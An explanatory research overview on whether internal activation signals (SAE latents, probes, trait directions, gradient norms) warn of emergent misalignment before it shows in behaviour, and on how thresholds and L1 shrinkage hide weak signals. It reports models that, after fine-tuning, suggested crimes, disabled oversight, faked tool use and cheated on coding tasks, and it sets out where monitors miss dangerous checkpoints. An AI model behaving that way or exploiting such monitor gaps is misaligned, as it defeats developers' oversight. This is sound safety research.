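# Weak signals of early misalignment and the thresholds that can hide them

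## What a weak signal is and where monitoring can lose it

A weak signal of misalignment is faint or partial evidence that a language model has picked up harmful tendencies, such as a slight rise in some internal quantity or a harmful answer that turns up once in several thousand. Misalignment here is behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or encouraging crime. Weak signals matter because a developer who notices a problem early can still stop a training run or clean the data. Most monitoring tools discard small values, usually for good reason, since most are noise. Whether they also discard useful evidence depends on fairly simple arithmetic, starting with what a monitor can measure.

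### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, which has around 4,000 entries in open models of seven to nine billion parameters. A single entry rarely means much on its own, so most monitoring work relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the hypothesis that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the scale of a concept's vector shows the concept's intensity. According to the paper, the hypothesis fails for some concepts in some models.

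A direction is a fixed vector of this kind, usually with length one. To measure how strongly a concept is present, we project the activation onto the direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and an activation of (1, 0) has a projection of 0.6.

Researchers often find a direction by contrasting two sets of activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built one for harmlessness from five standing instructions that told the model to be safe and five that told it the opposite. They paired each instruction with 30 questions and averaged the 150 activations in each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one. During later training, they ran 115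 neutral prompts every ten steps and recorded how far the average activation had moved along this direction.

Models appear to use many more concepts than an activation has entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how this can work in small artificial networks. The network gives concepts overlapping directions, which causes some interference but does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so a concept active at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one at 1.

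If one concept in the same plane is active at 1 and another at 0.3, the weak concept's reading is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. The activation still contains the weak concept, because anyone who knew which two concepts were active could solve two equations and recover 1 and 0.3 exactly. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps are much smaller, but they remain. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, a million directions in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.016. At that overlap, a concept active at strength 20 would shift the other's reading by about 0.3.

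### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to undo this packing. Its encoder multiplies an activation by learned weights to get one number per unit, called the pre-activation, and then sets most of these numbers to zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the units latents to distinguish them from the concepts the model really has. Each latent has its own direction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's strength, then adds the results and a constant. For example, on a token from a French recipe, an SAE might give 6.0 for a "French text" latent, 2.5 for a "cooking" latent and zero for the rest, and the decoder would rebuild the activation from those two directions and the constant.

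Training balances the error of this reconstruction against the number or strength of the latents in use. An L1 penalty is proportional to the summed strengths of the active latents, and an L0 penalty is proportional to their number. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest. Without a constraint like these, an SAE could rebuild activations very well from thousands of small contributions that nobody could interpret. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents and aimed for 80 or 160 active on each token, which at the sparser setting is roughly one latent in 800.

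An SAE's reconstructions of a model's activations lose some accuracy. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. They also cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the activation itself. What the SAE leaves out is therefore partly systematic, though that alone does not make it a sign of misalignment.

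### Probes, logits and sampling

A probe is a more direct instrument. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. One high-stakes example is a complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site, while a low-stakes one is a plea to friends to stop arguing about where to have dinner. The probe turns a new text's activations into a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a cutoff.

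A probe doesn't need an SAE, so it avoids an SAE's losses, but somebody has to know in advance what to look for. A low score is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two rarely active concepts share a single dimension. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either.

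The model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The sampler divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose only two tokens matter and the safe token's logit is 5 higher than the harmful one's. At temperature 1, the harmful token comes up about once in 150 draws. Halving the temperature doubles the difference to 10, and the harmful token then comes up about once in 22,000 draws.

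### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

To test whether a monitor misses weak signals, researchers need misalignment that they can produce deliberately and in small amounts. They can use emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

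Researchers score a model by asking it a fixed set of questions and having another model grade the answers. Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and count an answer as misaligned if it shows malice towards humans or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Nghiem and colleagues exclude refusals, code and incoherent text, then count answers with an alignment score below 30. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also requires a coherence score above 50 and a subject outside the training data, because a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally give risky answers about money.

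Percentages from different papers therefore do not measure quite the same thing. The scoring also has its own cutoff. If only answers with an alignment score below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate would stay at 0% even if every answer fell from 90 to 50.

The setting is useful because researchers can control the dose of bad examples. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code, although one latent associated with toxic characters already rose at 5%. Models trained only on correct answers serve as the control. The same share of bad examples can have different effects in different setups, however. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful chat instead of secure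 code. In standard tests, GPT-4o then gave under 0.4% misaligned answers at every mixture up to 90% insecure code.

Wang and colleagues point out that this is also an easy setting. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could spot it without much sampling, and the fine-tuning was brief. A monitor that fails here will probably fail elsewhere, but success here is much weaker evidence that it will work in other settings.

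### Three meanings of "weak"

People tend to call a signal weak if it is small on every token, occurs on only a few tokens or prompts, or concerns a low-probability output. A signal can be weak in one of these senses and strong in another, and the remedies differ.

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average projection onto some direction is 0.1 above normal if every token is 0.1 above normal, or if ten tokens are 10 above normal and the rest are normal. A monitor that uses the average cannot distinguish these two cases. One that uses the highest token value easily catches the ten-token burst but will probably miss the uniform rise.

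This may be why two studies of probes preferred different ways of combining tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, where the harmful part may be a few lines in a very long prompt. A probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens did better on long prompts, because averaging dilutes the evidence. McKenzie and colleagues found that averages, plain or weighted, generally beat the maximum. They think this is because the whole conversation often determines whether the stakes are high.

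Monitoring can also miss a strong signal if few prompts trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. If 1% of prompts related to the sea and 8.7% of the answers to them were misaligned, the overall rate would still be below 0.1%.

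An output can remain improbable even after a large change inside the model. In the two-token example, suppose the safe token's lead at temperature 1 shrinks from 10 points to 5. The harmful token becomes almost 150 times as likely, but a test with 100 draws would still miss it about half the time.

### Following one signal

For example, a model might be partway through fine-tuning on data that contains a little bad advice. Its strength along a direction for "malicious character", measured on ordinary prompts, was 0 at the start, is 0.4 now, and will be 1.0 after a few hundred more steps.

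A weak signal can first be lost when the SAE is trained. The L1 penalty is meant to keep most latents off, but it also grows with a latent's strength, so a reading that is too low can give a lower training loss than an accurate one. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose true strength of 1 is read as 0.5. In that idealised case, the penalty lowers every strength by 0.5, so the later strength of 1.0 would read as 0.5 and the present 0.4 would read as zero.

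Other SAEs have an explicit threshold. JumpReLU SAEs, which Lieberum and colleagues train with an L0 penalty, set a latent to zero if it is below a learned value and leave it unchanged if it is above. This keeps the list of active latents short enough to read. With a threshold of 0.7, the present value of 0.4 again becomes zero, while the later value of 1.0 is unchanged.

The signal must then exceed an alarm cutoff. Each alarm either needs someone to review it or automatically blocks a user, so the operator picks a cutoff that few harmless cases exceed. If the cutoff is 0.6, the later signal raises an alarm when the JumpReLU SAE gives it a value of 1.0, but not when the L1 SAE gives it 0.5. Even without an SAE, a cutoff can miss many cases. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases with a cutoff that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones.

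The sampler is on a different branch from the monitor, so zeroing a latent in the monitor doesn't change the model's activation, which still passes to the later layers and affects the logits. The sampler draws one piece of text and discards the alternatives. Suppose the strength of 0.4 has raised the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. A test with eight questions and 100 answers to each, the format that Dubiński and colleagues use, would find no harmful answers 92% of the time.

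### Shrinkage and censoring

Shrinkage and censoring both damage the signal in this example. Shrinkage distorts a value, as when 1.0 reads as 0.5. Censoring removes the value entirely. Under a threshold of 0.7, strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 all read as zero, so the original strength can't be recovered from the reading. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make a related distinction between detecting which latents are active and estimating how strong they are. The L1 penalty helps with detection but biases the estimates.

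*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that strengths from L1 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are systematically too low. An operator who sets thresholds on anomaly signals can often correct for this shrinkage by lowering the cutoff. If every strength drops by half a unit, for example, 1.0 and 1.5 become 0.5 and 1.0, so their order and the gap between them stay the same. Real SAEs may not shrink every latent equally, so a lower cutoff may not be enough. The more common mistake, though, is probably to forget the bias and use a cutoff set for another instrument.

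Choosing a different cutoff does not recover a censored value. Laboratory scientists have the same problem with instruments that have a limit of detection. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide for these scientists, explains that a reading below the limit means the quantity is small, not that it is zero. *Technology-Related Trace Elements in Paediatric Scalp-Hair Biomonitoring*, a review of hair tests in children, warns that filling in zeros can bias comparisons between groups, particularly when one group has more undetected values than the other. Zeros can also distort a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. If a latent's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.7, the monitor records zero both times.

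An SAE latent's zero can be genuine or can replace a value that fell below the threshold, and the two look identical, which leaves the SAE user worse off than the chemist. But the SAE user also has an advantage, because a monitor can store the pre-activation, which is the value before the threshold is applied.

### The question to test

Does the internal sign exist before the behaviour, and does it survive these steps?

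To test whether an internal quantity changes before misbehaviour appears, researchers can train models on increasing doses of bad data, or save copies of one model during training, and measure both the quantity and the rate of misbehaviour in each. An early sign should rise while the measured rate is still zero. It should also stay flat in models trained for just as long on harmless data, since otherwise it may reflect only training itself. Whether the sign appears to come first depends on how many answers are sampled, because zero misaligned answers out of 800 is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 270.

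To test whether a signal survives, researchers have to record it at every stage, from the raw projection through the pre-activation and the thresholded latent to the alarm score. If the pre-activation separates the models trained on bad data from the clean ones but the thresholded latent does not, the threshold removed the signal. If the raw projection does not separate them, a lower threshold on that direction would not have helped.

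## Testing whether internal signs appear before misaligned behaviour

An internal sign works as a warning only if it appears before the behaviour it warns of. Checking this requires finding when each one starts and comparing the two onsets on the same scale. Each published study does part of this, and the parts it leaves out affect what its results mean.

### How to compare the two onsets

Researchers must choose the questions, the number of answers, the grader and the rate that will count as misbehaviour before they see the internal data. If they choose these afterwards, they can make the internal signs appear to precede misbehaviour by almost any margin. They can then take measurements either over training time, using saved copies of one model (checkpoints), or across different doses of bad data, using separate models.

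The internal onset is the first point when the bad run leaves the range of matched harmless runs, which are the same except that they have good answers instead of bad ones. The lead time is the number of training steps from the internal onset to the behavioural onset.

Suppose an internal value and the misbehaviour rate both start rising from zero at step 0, the value by 0.01 per step and the rate by 0.1 percentage points per step. If the threshold for the internal value is set at 0.1 because no harmless run goes above that, the internal onset comes at step 10. If misbehaviour counts only once its rate reaches 6%, the behavioural onset comes at step 60, giving a lead time of 50 steps. A researcher with enough answers to detect a rate of 1% would put the behavioural onset at step 10 too, and find no lead time for the same model.

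The measurements also limit how precisely a lead time can be estimated. Checkpoints ten steps apart can't reveal a lead of five steps, and a small sample of answers shifts the measured behavioural onset by chance. With 72 answers and a true rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so the measured rate may well be 3% at one checkpoint and 9% at the next.

### A latent that rises at low doses

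Wang and colleagues varied the amount of incorrect data in fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran their 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. To get one stable ranking, they averaged the increases over nine models trained on obviously wrong answers.

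Some latents would top a ranking of two million even if none of them caused misalignment, so the researchers added a causal test. For each of the top 1,000 latents, they steered GPT-4o by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation of every token, and graded the answers. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect on misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. The most effective latent was tenth in the original ranking. It responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

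In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four open models, comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject. Most of the 200 latents that had risen furthest had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of them, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. The size of a latent's rise did not correlate with its effect under steering, so a monitor that tracks only the largest rises could miss a latent that rises slightly but strongly affects behaviour.

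In Wang and colleagues' dose experiment, the toxic persona latent had already risen when 5% of the examples (300) were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This is good evidence that an internal measure can move while a standard behavioural test shows no change. But it shows only that the latent appears at a lower dose of bad data than the misbehaviour does, which doesn't mean it appears earlier in training. Each dose is a separate model at the end of its training, and the 5% model won't go on to misbehave unless someone trains it on more bad data. In the run with 75% insecure code, the latent and the misbehaviour might still appear at the same step. The early part of that run isn't equivalent to the 5% model. Both have seen 300 bad examples, which the 75% run reaches after about 400 examples in total,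 but the 5% model has also seen 5,700 good ones, which probably pulled it in the other direction.

The 0% also depends on the grader. Wang and colleagues used a grader with a cutoff, and made it stricter than the one in the original study of emergent misalignment. For example, an answer that only expresses a desire for more power does not count as misaligned. The 5% models may already have been answering differently in ways the score did not capture. A score that measured degrees of misalignment would have helped to settle this, as would a method for estimating rates too low to appear in samples.

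The result also partly depends on hindsight. The researchers chose the latent by studying models that were already misaligned, but someone watching the first such run would have had 2.1 million latents and no reason to pick this one. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, which is few enough for a person to read through. The researchers don't know how well the causal test would work without questions that bring out the misbehaviour. They also warn that longer training may change a model too much for an ordinary SAE, and call for other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn latents for two models jointly.

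Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed their tests by skipping them, editing them or hard-coding the results. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active in it than in a control trained on honest solutions. The latent was less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning, but the model was already misbehaving in other ways. Compared with the control, it more often pretended to have used tools it lacked, disabled oversight and invented facts about events after its training data ended. The latent had picked up current misbehaviour that the main test didn't cover, rather than future misbehaviour. That is useful, perhaps more so than a short advance warning. The latent matched this misbehaviour only roughly, since steering with it made the model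 disable oversight and invent facts more often but did not increase its pretence about tools.

### Monitoring 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues tracked models through training, so their results are direct evidence about timing. They fine-tuned four open models of seven to nine billion parameters with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They built directions for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, they measured movement along each of these seven directions since the start of training.

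For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from these seven numbers. They fitted the forests to data from training on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics and a mostly harmless set in which some answers complied with harmful requests. They then tested them on data from training on risky financial advice, subtly false professional advice and number sequences with sinister associations.

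A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if it predicted more than 6%. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random dangerous checkpoint higher than a random safe one, was 0.989, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

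The alternatives did worse. The table shows each one with the fitting method that had the fewest misses, except for the persona direction, where Nghiem and colleagues chose the method using the calibration data.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
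| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main axes of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Seven axes fitted to the misalignment rate | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
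| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The choice of directions matters. Seven directions for concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The poor result for the SAE is only weak evidence against SAEs in general. The SAE had 256 latents, far fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 entries in the models' activations, and the researchers trained it in seconds on a small sample. They also gave it activations averaged over 115 prompts, which would dilute the signal from a latent active on only a few prompts. With a different fitting method, the same SAE reached an AUROC of 0.975 but still missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Its latents therefore ranked the checkpoints almost as well as the trait directions did, and most of the shortfall came from applying a fixed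 cutoff to badly scaled predictions.

The false alarm rate probably makes the monitor look better than it is. Training on the number sequences made none of the four models dangerous, so those 12 runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, and they can't have been very hard to tell from runs on bad advice. The other 95 safe checkpoints came from the early part of runs that later became dangerous. All five false alarms were among these 95, a rate of about 5%. They could also count as early warnings, since those runs did become dangerous.

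### Why the lead time was close to zero

In 24 of the test runs, the misalignment rate passed 6%. The monitor raised its alarm before that point in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, with a range from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. The alarm came earliest for LLaMA trained on risky financial advice, at an average of 10 steps, or one checkpoint, ahead. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor for deciding which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, because it takes little compute, but not for advance warning.

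The design largely explains this. The random forest learned to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, and the alarm used the same 6% threshold that defined danger, so even a perfect monitor would have a lead time of zero in every run. One could look for an earlier sign by training the forest to predict the rate 20 steps later, or by lowering the alarm's threshold and counting the extra false alarms in harmless runs.

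The monitor also had few chances to detect a sign before misaligned behaviour appeared, because the dangerous runs averaged about four safe checkpoints each, counting the one before training. The activations may well contain an earlier sign that this monitor was not built to use, but finding it would require more closely spaced checkpoints.

### Harmless training also moves activations

Nghiem and colleagues ran a particularly well-controlled comparison with a dataset about extreme sports. Each dangerous training answer is a first-person story that endorses reckless behaviour. For the same prompt, GPT-4o wrote a matching story with a sensible attitude to safety. The researchers trained each of the four models three times on 1,000 dangerous stories and three times on the 1,000 matching safe ones, so each model's dangerous and safe runs differed only in the answers.

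Training on the dangerous stories produced misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model, while training on the safe stories never produced more than 0.5%. Yet the safe stories also shifted the activations, by 72% as much as the dangerous ones in LLaMA and 65% as much in Qwen. A monitor that measured only the size of the shift would have to set its cutoff between the safe and dangerous levels.

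The pattern across all seven directions separated the two conditions better. The monitor's predicted misalignment rate after safe training was about a fifth of its prediction after dangerous training for LLaMA, and about two fifths for Qwen. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The misses included four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints had measured misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold between safe and dangerous, where the label is uncertain.

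Long training makes false alarms more common. When the researchers trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis of movement wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of steps and the average movement per step to the alarm, and another long harmless run to the calibration, cut false alarms to 2.8% in Gemma and zero in the other three models.

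Behavioural measures need the same control. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire repeatedly as various characters. Across four models, training on insecure code lowered the consistency of the answers by 75% on average, but training on secure code lowered it by 60%. Without the secure-code runs, the whole drop would have looked like a sign of misalignment.

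### Where a calibrated monitor fails

Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitors, without adjustment, to models trained by full fine-tuning, which changes all of the weights. The monitors based on decision trees missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints, although their AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93. Activations kept moving for about 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 under full fine-tuning, and the monitors' predictions were too low. Lowering the alarm cutoff from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms. But the researchers found that cutoff using the test labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

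Rewording the prompts behind the trait directions had a similar but smaller effect. The miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUROC barely changed. In both cases the signal remained, but the cutoff no longer fit it.

Other changes hurt detection more. A random forest fitted to the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 14B but none in Phi-4, which is the same size. Refitting it on Qwen 14B's training runs reduced its miss rate on that model to 16.4%.

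When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, probably because it measures movement from the start of training and these models had already moved most of the way by then. Refitting didn't help much. With the danger threshold at 15%, the refitted monitor flagged every checkpoint, and at 22% it missed 21% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. This kind of monitor therefore needs a starting model that there is good independent reason to trust.

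The most troubling failure for early warning occurs with new kinds of bad data. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of the fitting data and then tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. Examples from another subject can fill the gap, but only if they include serious misalignment in a model of the same type. When the researchers left out all the harmful-advice datasets, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints if the fitting data still included the extreme sports stories, and 68% if it didn't.

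### Sudden changes in the weights

The training process might give a sign of misalignment before anyone measures a trait. At every step, the optimiser computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the training loss. The gradient norm is the overall size of that list. Most training software already logs it, so if a spike reliably preceded misalignment, it would provide an alarm with almost no extra computation.

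Two studies from 2025 gave some reason to hope that internal signs appear before misaligned behaviour. Edward Turner and colleagues trained a minimal LoRA adapter on bad advice and reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. According to Truong's *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm peaked well before the behaviour changed. Truong's paper is a speculative attempt to describe machine learning and prebiotic chemistry in one framework, and it adds no measurements of its own on this point.

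A transition in the weights can show up as a turn in their path during training. Turner and colleagues took the adapter's weights five steps before and five steps after a given step, and subtracted the weights at that step from each. This gives two vectors, one pointing back along the path and one pointing forward. Their cosine similarity is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it doubles back, so a spike marks a sudden turn.

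In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They trained the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and also tried the reverse order. In the first bad phase, the path turned sharply at about step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't recur in the later phases. Instead, the measure went up and down throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

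The gradient norm gave no clear warning either. It jumped when the researchers switched the data, whether from bad advice to good or from good to bad, so an alarm based on such jumps would mostly detect a change of dataset. It also spiked near step 200, but the researchers regard that spike as spurious.

Rao and colleagues report finding no reproducible internal transition that predicts when misalignment begins. Their evidence is limited because they used a single base model and mainly one dataset, and they appear to have compared the turn in the smaller of two adapters with the misalignment rate of the larger one. Their finding doesn't refute Arnold and Lörch's result, which concerns the order of two events in particular runs. But anyone planning to set an alarm on gradient norms or sharp turns should first check these signals on their own model, with harmless runs alongside.

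In the same study, about 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to correct the misaligned model and protect it against a second round of bad advice. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again when they retrained it on bad advice. A matched harmless run should therefore have the same answer length as well as the same subject, or the monitor may learn to detect long answers.

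### A sign in the first training step

The sign that appears earliest in training comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf measured probabilities instead of grading answers, which is a coarser method. The test pairs each of a set of ordinary questions with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin is the log-probability the model gives to the misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives to the aligned one. This margin can rise long before a misaligned answer appears in a sample.

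Nadaf computed the first optimiser step for two versions of a dataset. Both contain the same insecure code, but in one the user asks for it for educational purposes, a change that largely removed the broad misalignment in the original experiments. The first step on plain insecure code pushed the margin further towards misalignment than the first step on the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was small, about 7% of the push that the two versions had in common. The first step also predicted how far the margin would move on each group of prompts by step 375, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80.

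This measure would make a poor alarm, even though it seems to forecast misalignment from the very start of training. The first step mostly predicts which prompts are easy to move, and the margin rose in the educational runs too. A first step on ordinary harmless chat pointed more strongly towards misalignment than one on insecure code, so a cutoff on this measure would flag the harmless chat first.

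The models' later behaviour didn't confirm the difference either. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and Nadaf considers misalignment in free answers to be weak at that scale.

Another of Nadaf's results helps to explain why a signal could exist so early. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious, and extracted the directions that separated the activations in the two runs. Removing these directions throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Removing random directions made no difference.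 An ordinary model therefore seems to contain the mechanisms for misaligned behaviour before fine-tuning, so a monitor has to detect increased use of them rather than their presence.

### Do artificially misaligned models stand for natural ones?

All the results so far, whether or not internal signs appeared before the behaviour, come from models that researchers made misaligned on purpose, usually by briefly training a finished model on a narrow dataset. Researchers call these model organisms. Natural misalignment would more likely arise during a long and varied training process, and its internal signs might be fainter.

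Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways, adjusting the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Then they tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations.

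The results varied widely even though the models' behaviour was matched. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was usually among the least successful tools on models whose quirk came from altered data within the normal post-training process, the most realistic of the seven methods. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models, but only 16.3% on models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

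This gives a reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that the signals in emergent misalignment experiments are stronger than natural ones would be. The models had only about a billion parameters, the quirks were benign, and the researchers examined finished models, so they didn't measure lead times. One step towards realism, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, made some quirks harder to find but others easier.

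Wang and colleagues studied one case that arose more naturally, in which a version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. By the end of training, it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. This would be a good setting for testing a persona latent over time, but the researchers report the latent's rise only for the GPT-4o model trained on synthetic examples of cheating.

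### What "early" means so far

The evidence that internal signs appear early shows only that an internal measure can change when a particular test, with a particular cutoff, scores zero for the same amount of bad data or the same kind of misbehaviour. None of these studies shows a measure that reliably changes at an earlier training step than the behaviour and also distinguishes harmful training from harmless training. An operator who sees a persona latent rise has reason to inspect the data and test the model more widely, but shouldn't count on having time to act before the behaviour starts.

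A more informative experiment would not be especially difficult. It could repeat the run with 25% bad health advice, saving a checkpoint every step or two, with the toxic persona latent chosen in advance as the internal signal to measure. Each checkpoint would be used to record the latent's raw strength and the probabilities of a fixed set of harmful answers, and the same measurements would be made in runs of equal length on good advice. If the latent left the range seen in the good-advice runs while the probabilities were still within theirs, it would be an early sign in the ordinary sense.

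## Measuring and correcting the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty

Tracking a latent's strength at every checkpoint requires readings that follow its real strength. An L1 penalty makes these readings too low, and for a single latent, a few lines of algebra give the size of the error.

### The bias for a single latent

Suppose an activation contains one concept at strength g, and the SAE has a latent with the right direction and a length of one. If the latent's reading is a, the reconstruction is off by g − a. Training minimises the squared error plus the penalty:

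(g − a)² + λa

Here λ is the L1 coefficient, and a cannot be negative. The slope of this cost is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero when a = g − λ/2. If g is below λ/2, that value would be negative, and the best allowed reading is zero. So:

a = max(0, g − λ/2)

With an L1 coefficient of λ = 0.4, the SAE subtracts 0.2 from a signal's true strength, down to a minimum of 0. A strength of 1.0 reads as 0.8, which is 20% too low, while 0.3 reads as 0.1, which is two thirds too low, and 0.15 reads as 0. Training produces these low readings because they reduce the total loss. For a true strength of 1.0, an accurate reading gives a loss of 0.4, all from the penalty, while a reading of 0.8 gives 0.36, made up of 0.04 in squared error and 0.32 in penalty.

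The directions need a fixed length because an SAE could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

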